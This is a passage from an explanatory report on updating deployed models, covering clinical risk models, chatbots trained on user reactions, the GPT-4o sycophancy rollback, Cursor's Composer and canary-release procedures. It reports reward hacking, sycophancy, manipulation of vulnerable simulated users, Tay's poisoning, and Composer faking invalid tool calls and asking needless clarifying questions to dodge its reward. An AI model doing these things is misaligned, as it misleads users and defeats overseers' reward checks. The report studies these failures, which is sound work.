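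They measure the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In the example above, the old model was right for 840 patients, and the new one can be right for at most 750 of them, so compatibility is at most 89%. On three prediction tasks, they found that ordinary retraining did not reliably produce compatible updates. Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

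total loss = L + λ · D

L is the ordinary loss and D is the loss on cases that the old model got right, so training penalizes new errors more than errors the old model also made. A larger λ makes the update more compatible but usually less accurate. The penalty can also slow adaptation to concept drift if the labels used to judge the old model are out of date.

This measure needs a fixed threshold that separates right answers from wrong ones, but many hospital models only rank patients by risk. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) therefore measures how many of the patient pairs that the old model ranked correctly are still in the right order after the update. Overall accuracy can hide such changes in ranking. Bilionis and colleagues also warn that updates meant to restore performance can introduce new risks.

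Telling users about an update may help them adjust to it sooner. Davis and colleagues cite an American surgical risk calculator that displays a banner about recent changes and invites users to report concerns. They think a banner is not enough after an extensive revision, or when a hospital brings back a model it had paused. The doctors in the example would need to know that the model has become less reliable for younger patients, which they could not learn from an announcement of higher overall accuracy.

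## Training chatbots and coding assistants on user reactions

Developers can train a chatbot on users' reactions to its answers. Users can therefore influence its next update more directly than doctors influence a hospital model's through the tests they order and the treatments they give. These reactions are easy to collect and arrive within seconds. But a reaction records how a user felt about an answer, which may not match whether the answer was right or helped them.

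### How a reaction becomes a training signal

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust it with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes answers with a high reward more likely.

The simplest reaction to use is a rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to messages from its chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, and training needs a score for answers that no user has seen. The team therefore trained a second model, called a reward model, on a million past messages to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They deliberately raised the share of messages with hearts in this training set to 10%. This label shift makes the predicted probabilities far too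 high but should leave the ranking of answers about the same.

Meta then trained three versions of its chatbot, giving the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. It compared them in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random. A weight of 0.3 raised the number of hearts by 28%, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million prompts, but the average helpfulness score fell by 16%. With a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%.

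The model also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often end a pleasant conversation with a heart, so past messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of answers with "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% at the highest weight, and in some conversations the model said it at every turn. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developers wanted. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals.

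Coding assistants can use a more practical reaction, which is whether the programmer accepts a suggested edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method for Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next change. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, then

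expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only when p is above 25%. After training with a more complicated reward of this kind, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work, but saw fewer unwanted ones.

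A user's next message can also serve as a signal, even without a rating. In the method of Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, the model reassesses its earlier answer with the user's next message added to the prompt. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, the training signal is

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

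Here π is the probability that the model assigns, y_i is the token, y_<i is the tokens before it, x is the conversation so far, and o is the user's next message. Suppose a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets a whole sentence and complains. With the complaint in the prompt, the model might give the first unnecessary word a probability of 5% instead of 50%. A_i is then log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in such answers. If the user changes the subject instead, adding that message to the prompt barely affects the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing.

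### Approval now and benefit later

Someone who asks a chatbot about a business plan can tell at once whether the answer is encouraging, but may need a year to find out whether the advice was good. A thumbs-up is an immediate substitute for a delayed label, which is whether the answer had a lasting benefit. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that ratings collected during a conversation can mislead when the consequences come later.

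There is some evidence of this from real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user left personal judgements and decisions to the AI. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

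The study also found about 50 cases in which people sent partners or relatives messages the AI had drafted, and many soon regretted it. The study does not show that these same people had first given a thumbs-up. Asking users for feedback later would not always help either, because most users who had acted on false beliefs that the AI had confirmed still held those beliefs.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes that evaluators rate an answer only after seeing its likely consequences, which a language model simulates. This removes part of the reward for pleasing but inaccurate answers, as long as the simulation is realistic.

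Averages can also hide harm to a minority of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would see only about two with vulnerable users.

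### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind affected ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to please users at the expense of honesty.

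This was a periodic update. OpenAI trained a new version, tested it and then released it to all users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and nothing in it suggests that the released model kept learning from its conversations.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of fresh data and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

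Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary reward but 0.3 higher on predicted ratings. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.7 and the ratings 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.05 lower overall. With equal weights, it scores 0.05 higher, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

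OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and it released the update.

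The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures for such tests, and the update had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A good result could therefore show that the training had raised ratings without showing that the answers were better. The copying loop in the pneumonia example causes the same problem, because the model's influence on the test data makes its results look better.

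By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This error differs from over-fitting to a short training window, because a year of ratings would have contained the same preference for agreeable answers. Collecting more ratings would have given the model a more precise estimate of what users like, but would not have corrected the target.

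### Cursor's Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, comes closer to continuous learning. It reads files, runs commands and edits code on a programmer's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes its training loop. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and uses these to update the model's parameters. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions in one day.

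The cycle is short because this kind of reinforcement learning works best on data from the same version of the model that it is updating. Data from older versions make it more likely that training pushes a behaviour too far. But a short cycle also means a short training window. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and needs large batches. Large batches reduce the error from chance, but they don't make a five-hour window representative. For example, a window that covers the working day in Europe will contain few programmers from California.

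In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of lasting value than a heart reaction, because the programmer has had a chance to run it. Still, most feedback arrives within an hour, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for months.

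Composer learned two ways to game its reward. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format requests it writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to produce an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because the failure would not count against it. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

The other trick was to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. On a task with a 40% chance of success, an edit has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking a question earns more even when the instruction is clear. Cursor was monitoring the share of responses that contained edits, saw it fall steeply and changed the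 reward to stabilize it.

Tab's reward is designed to create a similar incentive, because a programmer who is typing would rather see no suggestion than a poor one, whereas someone who asks Composer for a change wants it made. The same drop in activity can therefore improve one product and harm another, and developers cannot tell which has happened from the reward alone.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such gaming harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated training environment gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempt at gaming works like a bug report. The argument is fairly strong for code, because users can run the code and see whether it works.

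But this depends on the reward capturing what users want, and both of Composer's tricks worked because the reward did not. Cursor says it caught the fall in editing through its own monitoring, not user complaints. The GPT-4o update is a clearer counterexample, since the users who tried it before release seemed to like the behaviour that OpenAI later had to remove. Users are less likely to report gaming that pleases them than gaming that gets in their way.

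### Learning from users' next messages

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested their method by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 14,000 real conversations from a public collection. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and it also improved slightly on tests of knowledge, writing, mathematics and coding. A smaller model improved more on general chat, but its score on hard mathematics and coding problems fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

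The 14,000 conversations came from a subset rich in feedback. When the team used a random sample of the same size, the gains for Qwen3-8B were smaller and its score in mathematics and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4. These tests show that users' next messages contain useful information, but not whether a model stays reliable through many rounds of updates, because each model trained only on a fixed set of old conversations.

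In a further experiment, a simulated user's style preferences switched to their opposite after 250 interactions, an example of abrupt concept drift. The model quickly reversed what it had learned. In another run, a model learned three compatible preferences in sequence, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones.

A model that can adapt this quickly may respond to a passing mood as readily as to a lasting change, and it may also follow a user who is trying to corrupt it. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot by itself distinguish harmless feedback from hostile feedback.

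Hostile users are an old problem for chatbots. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young Americans, on Twitter and expected it to improve as it talked with more people. Within 24 hours, some users mounted a coordinated attack and Tay began to post offensive messages, according to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Microsoft took Tay offline and admitted that it had not prepared for this kind of attack.

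Even well-meant feedback can teach a model the wrong lesson if the model applies it too widely. Suppose a user asks for a short explanation of how a computer stores data, then points out a factual mistake, asks for a comparison with a kitchen, and requests a poem. The model should apply the correction whenever the question comes up again. The kitchen comparison suits some readers and topics, and the request for a poem has nothing to do with the quality of the explanation.

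*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SLIFT, which uses a frozen copy of the model to split each user message into parts and label them "Fix", "Spec" or "Null". A Fix is something every correct answer to the task needs, a Spec is an optional refinement, and a Null contains nothing to learn from. SLIFT then trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to the frozen model. The first learns from the Fixes and writes a default answer. The second learns from the Specs when to keep that answer and when to suggest a change.

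On MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score on new tasks from 49.2 to 55.9. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which learns from the whole message at once, reached 49.6.

Further tests on a larger model, Ministral3-14B, show why limiting each lesson matters. When Li and colleagues taught Fixes and Specs to the same adapter, the MemoryBench score fell from 53.2 to 51.1. When they trained the second adapter without any examples in which it should leave the answer alone, it learned to apply refinements where nobody wanted them. The share of prompts on which the model followed all instructions fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, below the original model's score of about 66%.

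SLIFT gained less from real feedback than from simulated feedback. Li and colleagues judged that 97% of the simulated tasks had fully usable feedback, compared with 50% of the real ones, so experiments with simulated users probably make this kind of learning look easier than it is. SLIFT also relies on the model's own judgement of what counts as a Fix. If the model accepts a user's false correction, it may learn the error as a general rule. The team tested only two successive rounds of updates, too few to reveal a slow decline.

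### A small model that learns every night

A much longer experiment did find a decline. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) let small language models train on their own work every night. Most runs used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a phone. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop where it had to find and buy what a user had asked for. A simulated user reacted to each attempt, and a judge then chose which attempts to keep as lessons. At night, the system trained an adapter on the new lessons and replayed recent ones.

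Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated lives, some a year long, and mainly varied the judge. The table shows average scores from the first experiment, out of 100, on a fixed set of test tasks. The model scored about 13 before any training.

| Who chose the lessons | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23 |
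| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

A one-week trial would have been misleading. On day 7, the model that judged its own work averaged 55, not far below the 62 it reached when its work was judged by the true outcome, but it then lost most of the gain. In a year-long test of the version that also received user feedback, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended at 5. Three other adapter designs, meant to protect earlier learning, did not stop the decline.

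Kongsilp next had a separate, frozen model score the user's reactions. Politeness caused the worst failures. In one case, a shopper wanted men's loafers and the model bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying, and the judge gave this reaction the top score. In three of five lives, the model almost stopped buying anything after learning from one to three such failures on the first night.

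An improved judge first checked whether the user's reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and abandoned requests for success, down from 15.8% with the earlier judge. With the improved judge, four of five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at least 90% of their lessons were correct.

Kongsilp leaves the cause of this slow decline open, but over-fitting is one possibility. The strict judge accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome was used to select them. The replay memory held roughly 40 to 50 lessons, so each one stayed in training for about three weeks instead of two days. Subasri and colleagues saw over-fitting in Toronto when they trained too many times on the same patients. A run that used the true outcome but only two lessons a day would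 show whether the small number of lessons caused the decline.

Interpreting a user's reaction correctly does not help if the user can't see the result. Kongsilp also tested customer-service tasks in which the model had to change a booking or order in a database the customer never saw. Customers often sincerely thanked the model for work it had not done, and 80% of the examples it learned from were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23% to 4%.

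The same model still fell from 23% to 13% when its successes were judged by the true outcome. All its lessons were correct, but about three quarters came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its score on airline tasks rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. These figures are rough because there were only three lives per condition and the tests were small, but they suggest that a model that learns only from its successes can get better at what it already does well and worse at other tasks.

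Across 97 of the shopping lives, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night is better evidence, since all lives start at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

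These collapses may be unusually sudden because the skill was simple. In the shop, the model mostly learned to complete a purchase, which it did in 19% of test tasks before training and 99% after training with the true outcome as judge. A larger model with subtler skills might decline more slowly. Kongsilp designed the improved judge after seeing the earlier one fail with the same simulated shoppers, so the improved judge's success in the shop is not an independent test.

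### Keeping the model fixed and storing lessons in memory

Instead of changing the model, an operator can store lessons as text for it to look up. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this with simulated bank customers. After each conversation, the agent wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that", and it could search these rules in later conversations. All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they used.

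The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times. Without memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts, although it could search the bank's policy documents. Its success rate rose to 10.3% when it was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it also received the correct actions after a failure. With these corrections, the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7%.

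Even with stored lessons, Mistral Large sometimes failed tasks it had already solved. After solving a task, it succeeded again on the next attempt 88% of the time when it learned from verdicts alone, but only 65% of the time when it learned from corrections. However, it solved twice as many tasks at least once when it learned from corrections, 32 compared with 16.

The gains came almost entirely from repeated tasks. The first round covered every task once, so by its end the memory held lessons from nearly all the other tasks. Yet Mistral Large solved only five or nine tasks on the first attempt with memory, depending on the feedback, and six without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the tasks had little in common. They did not test new types of task, and all the feedback was correct, unlike the polite thanks in Kongsilp's experiments.

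Li and colleagues tested four memory systems on new tasks with Qwen3-8B. The systems averaged between 43.0 and 47.5 on MemoryBench, below the 49.2 that the model scored without memory. The same four systems also lowered the average score of Ministral3-14B.

Storing lessons in memory therefore mostly moves over-fitting from the model's parameters to the stored rules. The parameters stay fixed, so new lessons cannot cause catastrophic forgetting, but a stored rule can still fit one case too closely or apply to too many others. Suppose a bank's agent waives a fee during a one-week promotion and stores the rule "when a customer complains about a fee, waive it". The agent has learned from a coincidence in recent data, like a retrained hospital model that treats a nursing home's address as a danger sign. Tablan and colleagues accept that a rule general enough to be useful can be wrong for a situation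 that only looks similar.

A person can read a bad rule and delete it, whereas a bad lesson in the parameters is spread over many numbers. But someone has to notice the bad rule first, and concept drift makes this harder because a rule that was correct when the agent wrote it can become wrong when the bank changes its policy. Tablan and colleagues told their agent never to contradict or weaken a verified rule, which protects good lessons but could also preserve outdated ones. Their system has automatic steps for removing old rules and resolving conflicts, and the agent is supposed to trust the bank's documents over its memory. The bank's policies never changed during the experiment, so it did not test whether these safeguards can handle such drift.

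## Testing, releasing and reversing model updates

When a drift detector raises an alarm, the operator can leave the model alone, recalibrate it, retrain it, alert a person or restore an earlier version. The best response depends on the cause, which the alarm does not identify.

### Choosing a response

A monitoring alarm may be false. Hospital quality control distinguishes common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter of results in a stable system, from special-cause variation, which comes from an unexpected change. Feng and colleagues apply this distinction to clinical models and raise alarms only for special causes.

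*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasting models whose monitor used the same errors that guided the updates. Errors in neighbouring forecasts depended on each other, which broke the monitor's statistical guarantee. The monitor could raise alarms when nothing harmful had happened, and its protective response could then make the forecasts worse. Updating also hid lasting changes from the monitor, while a frozen copy of the original model gave a clearer signal.

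Feng and colleagues suggest tracing the cause of a real decline in performance with a cause-and-effect diagram, a standard tool in quality improvement. The decline goes at the head of the diagram, and the branches list possible causes, such as label shift, covariate shift or concept drift. They advise paying particular attention to the inputs that influence the model most. But a chart of each input's importance can be misleading, because a rise in importance means that the input's values have moved into a range to which the existing model gives more weight. The input may even have become less predictive.

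If a data feed has broken, the operator should repair the feed. If only the frequency of the outcome has changed, recalibration may be enough. Logistic recalibration converts the model's probability p into a corrected probability p′:

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b · log(p/(1 − p))

In the earlier sepsis example, the share of patients with sepsis rose from 10% to 20%. The odds of sepsis rose from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so b stays at 1 and a is log 2.25, or about 0.81. A patient whose old estimate was 47% now correctly gets 67%. Recalibration estimates only two numbers, so it needs roughly a twenty-fifth as many cases as refitting a model with 50 coefficients. But as long as b is positive, recalibration doesn't change how patients are ranked, so it cannot fix a model that now ranks them in the wrong order.

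When the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the model needs retraining, which requires enough new labels. Until they arrive, the operator can alert someone who may know the cause or can label a sample. Rolling back to an earlier version is the right response when an update caused the problem. It does little good when the relation has changed, because the earlier version learned the old relation too.

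An alarm can trigger the training of a new model without deploying it. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (2026) describes such a system for models that forecast heat and fluid flow ten seconds ahead. Depending on the evidence, the system keeps the current model, records a warning, fine-tunes the model or trains a new one in the background. Any new version must pass a set of tests before it replaces the current one.

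### What to test a challenger on

Engineers call the updated version the challenger and the version in use the incumbent. The most important test uses cases that arrived after the challenger's training window. If a hospital retrains on patients from June to August, it can test on patients from September, when predictions based on a pattern that held only in the summer will probably be wrong. If the hospital then retrains with September's patients included and releases the result, it is releasing a model that it has not tested.

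Testing the challenger on September's patients cannot show how it will perform in influenza season, so the hospital should also test it on patients from last winter. A poor score on old cases may mean that the challenger has lost something useful it had learned, or that the old labels follow a rule that no longer applies, as with the records from before the new hypertension guideline.

An average can hide a serious loss in a small group. If a challenger is 1.6 points more accurate for 95% of patients and 10 points less accurate for the other 5%, its overall accuracy still rises by one point. An average can also hide larger individual errors, so the heat-and-flow system promotes a challenger only if it lowers the average error without making extreme errors worse.

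A fair test also needs labels that are independent of the incumbent, which may have influenced the recorded ones. In the earlier pneumonia example, copied answers raised the recorded rate to 19%. Against those records, the incumbent is off by one percentage point, while a challenger with the correct rate of 10% appears to be off by nine.

Small differences take many cases to detect. Sadeghian and colleagues give a formula for a test in which both models score the same cases. With their fairly lenient standard of evidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, it simplifies to about

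n = 3.4 · ψ/δ²

where n is the number of labelled cases, δ is the difference in accuracy and ψ is the share of cases that exactly one of the models gets right. If ψ is 10%, detecting a three-point improvement takes about 380 cases, and a one-point improvement takes about 3,400. To detect a one-point improvement in a group that makes up 5% of patients, a hospital would need about 68,000 patients in total. It can usually rule out only large losses in small groups.

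### Retrain-Alert-Rollback

Sadeghian and colleagues combine several of these responses in a procedure called Retrain-Alert-Rollback, or RAR. It allows retraining only if three conditions hold:

- A drift detector has raised an alarm.
- Labels have arrived for at least 70% of a training window of 2,700 cases that starts at the estimated onset of the drift.
- The incumbent's accuracy has fallen by at least a set amount, which is five percentage points by default.

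RAR measures the fall in accuracy by comparing the latest 500 labelled cases with 1,000 cases from before the drift. It leaves out the 200 cases just before the estimated onset, because detectors react late and some of those cases may already reflect the change. If the detector has raised an alarm but labels are scarce or accuracy has fallen only slightly, RAR alerts a person and keeps the current model in use. It can still retrain if more labels arrive while the alarm is active.

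A new challenger then goes through a canary release, in which it first handles only one case in five, until 300 of its cases have labels. It then handles every case until another 600 have labels, while the incumbent makes predictions in the background for comparison.

RAR rolls back to the incumbent if the challenger's accuracy trails by more than a set margin, if the challenger does worse than always guessing the most common answer, if the inputs appear corrupted, or if the labels take too long to arrive. Without labels, RAR rolls back because of disagreement between the models only if the challenger has also started to give the same answer every time while the incumbent's answers still vary. Disagreement alone is a poor reason to reject the challenger, because after an abrupt drift a correct challenger may disagree with an outdated incumbent on nearly every case.

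Avoiding rollback is not enough for promotion. At the end of the second stage, RAR counts the cases that only the challenger got right (b) and those that only the incumbent got right (c), and calculates

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

The challenger replaces the incumbent if z is at least 1. If the challenger has 40 cases and the incumbent has 30, z is 1.2 and the challenger replaces it. If the challenger has 36 and the incumbent has 30, z is 0.7 and the incumbent stays. The threshold is low, since a challenger that is no better than the incumbent has about a 16% chance of reaching it.

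After a rollback, RAR temporarily blocks retraining. If corrupted inputs caused the rollback, the block lasts for 5,000 cases or until 200 inputs in a row look normal, whichever comes first. If the challenger was not good enough, the block lasts 1,500 cases, but RAR can lift it early if accuracy collapses while the inputs are clean and enough labels are available. A single fixed waiting period could prevent the system from responding to real drift soon after a data fault.

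The planned test of these separate blocks was inconclusive because neither they nor a fixed 5,000-case block was active when the real drift began. Sadeghian and colleagues then built a stream in which the timing mattered. In all 30 runs, the fixed block was still preventing retraining when the drift began, but RAR's block had ended. Average accuracy was 62.5% with the fixed block and 67.0% with RAR. This second test shows that separate blocks can help, but not how often they would, because the drift began only about 150 cases after RAR's block ended.

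### How long an update takes

Collecting labels and running a canary release take time. Let L_D be the number of cases before the detector responds, τ the label delay in cases, W the size of the training window and θ the share of it that must have labels. The canary stages need W_1 and W_2 labelled cases, and the challenger handles a share p of cases in the first stage. The time from the start of a drift to promotion is then about

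L = max(L_D, τ + θW) + (τ + W_1/p) + (τ + W_2)

With a label delay of 800 cases and the other default settings, the parts are

- 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 = 2,690 cases to collect training labels
- 800 + 300/0.2 = 2,300 cases for the first canary stage
- 800 + 600 = 1,400 cases for the second

The total is 6,390 cases if the detector responds within the first 2,690. A payment system may process that many in minutes, but a hospital that scores 50 patients a day would need about 128 days, so an update prompted by winter illness might not be ready until spring.

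The challenger handles 460 cases in the first canary stage and 1,400 in the second, so one that passes the first stage but fails the second may affect about 1,860 cases. Checks during each stage can stop a poor challenger sooner. A silent trial, like the one before CHARTwatch went live in Toronto, exposes nobody to the new model but can't show how people will respond to it.

### When the canary costs more than it saves

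Sadeghian and colleagues tested RAR on 13 data streams. Eight were real, including electricity prices, weather records and signals from insect sensors, and five were real streams with added drift or corruption. They compared RAR with six baselines: never updating, retraining every 2,700 cases, retraining whenever ADWIN raised an alarm, sending alerts only, adding a canary to alarm-triggered retraining, and weighing the expected benefit of each retraining against its cost. The model was a Hoeffding tree. The score was

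number of correct predictions − cost of retraining, alerts and rollbacks

The costs are measured in prediction errors. An alert costs 5% as much as retraining, and a rollback costs 20% as much.

They had predicted that RAR would beat the simpler policies on most streams, but it did not. When retraining cost as much as one error, at least one of scheduled and alarm-triggered retraining scored higher than RAR on every stream, though by only 0.1 on one of them. RAR beat scheduled retraining only on the poker stream, which had almost no drift, and beat alarm-triggered retraining on only three streams.

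RAR did better at higher costs. On four streams, it beat never updating, scheduled retraining and alarm-triggered retraining over some range of costs.

| Data stream | Cost of retraining at which RAR beat all three |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with added corruption and then drift | 41 to 1,013 errors |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 errors |
| Forest cover, with added gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 errors |
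| Electricity prices, with added abrupt drift | 237 to 961 errors |

Below each range, RAR's precautions did more harm than good, and above it, never updating was better. The cost-aware policy was harder for RAR to beat. When each retraining was counted as 1,000 errors, RAR clearly did better than that policy on five streams and clearly did worse on seven.

These costs are measured relative to the harm from one error. A day of an engineer's time may be equivalent to hundreds of unwanted film recommendations, but to less than one missed case of sepsis. The results therefore favour frequent retraining where errors are most serious, but only if the score measures the harm. The score counted every error equally, so it would not reflect that missed cases matter more to a hospital than false alarms.

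Removing the canary release from RAR raised its score on 11 of the 13 streams when each retraining counted as one error. This also removed rollback, because RAR can roll back only during a canary release. In a separate comparison, adding a canary release to alarm-triggered retraining lowered the score on 11 streams.

For example, suppose a drift lowers the incumbent's accuracy from 80% to 60%, and a good challenger would restore it to 80%. In the first canary stage, the incumbent still handles 1,840 of the 2,300 cases, which adds 368 errors. Now suppose a bad challenger is 20 points less accurate than the incumbent and would stay in use for 10,000 cases without a canary. It would cause 2,000 extra errors, but the first canary stage limits them to 92. The canary then reduces total errors only if more than about 16% of challengers are this bad. This threshold is higher if the canary also rejects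 good challengers by mistake, and on the forest-cover data it rejected many that would have helped.

The rollback tests were also disappointing. RAR's input checks caught 99.9% of obvious corruption but only 0.5% of a subtler kind designed to evade them. RAR rolled back after the subtle corruption in 22 of 30 runs, but it still made many more errors than alarm-triggered retraining, partly because it trained on fewer labelled cases.

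RAR retrained less often than alarm-triggered retraining before the added drift began. In the electricity data with abrupt drift, it retrained twice in that period, compared with 17 times for alarm-triggered retraining. RAR also tended to do better when drifts were far enough apart for it to finish adapting, although one such result reversed when Sadeghian and colleagues replaced the tree with naive Bayes.

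The best settings depended on the data. Sending 10% of cases to the challenger instead of 20% gained about 12,400 points on one stream and lost about 2,900 on another. An operator who wants a canary should therefore replay past updates on its own data before choosing the settings.

Sadeghian and colleagues warn that an automatic rollback may quietly restore a model whose weaknesses had led the operator to retrain it. They recommend keeping a person involved in the decision in credit, healthcare and fraud detection.

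### Small losses that add up

An operator may accept an update that is slightly less accurate if it is faster, cheaper or easier to explain. But if the operator allows each update to be up to one point less accurate than the version before it, ten updates can lower accuracy by ten points without any of them exceeding the limit. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be about as good as the previous one.

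In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated successive model updates under rules that let an update lose up to five points of sensitivity or specificity if it improved the other measure. In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Each pair of such updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points. In another, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

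| Approval rule | Final sensitivity, proposals slowly worsen | Final sensitivity, proposals improve and then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing proposed updates only with the latest version of the model let losses accumulate. Comparing them only with the original version prevented this but let the model lose later improvements, because almost any update was better than a weak original. Comparing them with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

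That last rule also limits mistaken approvals. Each statistical test uses part of a fixed error budget, and the system recovers that part once the test is old enough. A variant gives the developer more budget after a proven improvement. Both versions slow approval. When every proposal was four points better than the current model, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole simulation under the stricter rule and 77.1% when proposals were compared with only the latest version. By the end, both had reached about 80%.

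The protection fails when drift keeps changing which model is better. In a simulation of such drift, comparing new models with every approved version gave a final sensitivity of 63.3%, while never updating gave 77.3%. The tests approved models that looked good only at certain times. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem, since the earlier guarantees hold only when the data come from an unchanging source. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts could review a model thoroughly every couple of years and leave routine approvals in between to an automatic procedure.

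Cursor can release several versions of its coding agent in a day if its tests show no significant decline. With releases this frequent, losses too small to detect could add up within weeks if the tests compare each version only with the one before. Testers could measure the total change by scoring the newest version and a frozen copy of an earlier one on the same current cases.

### Reusing the same test set

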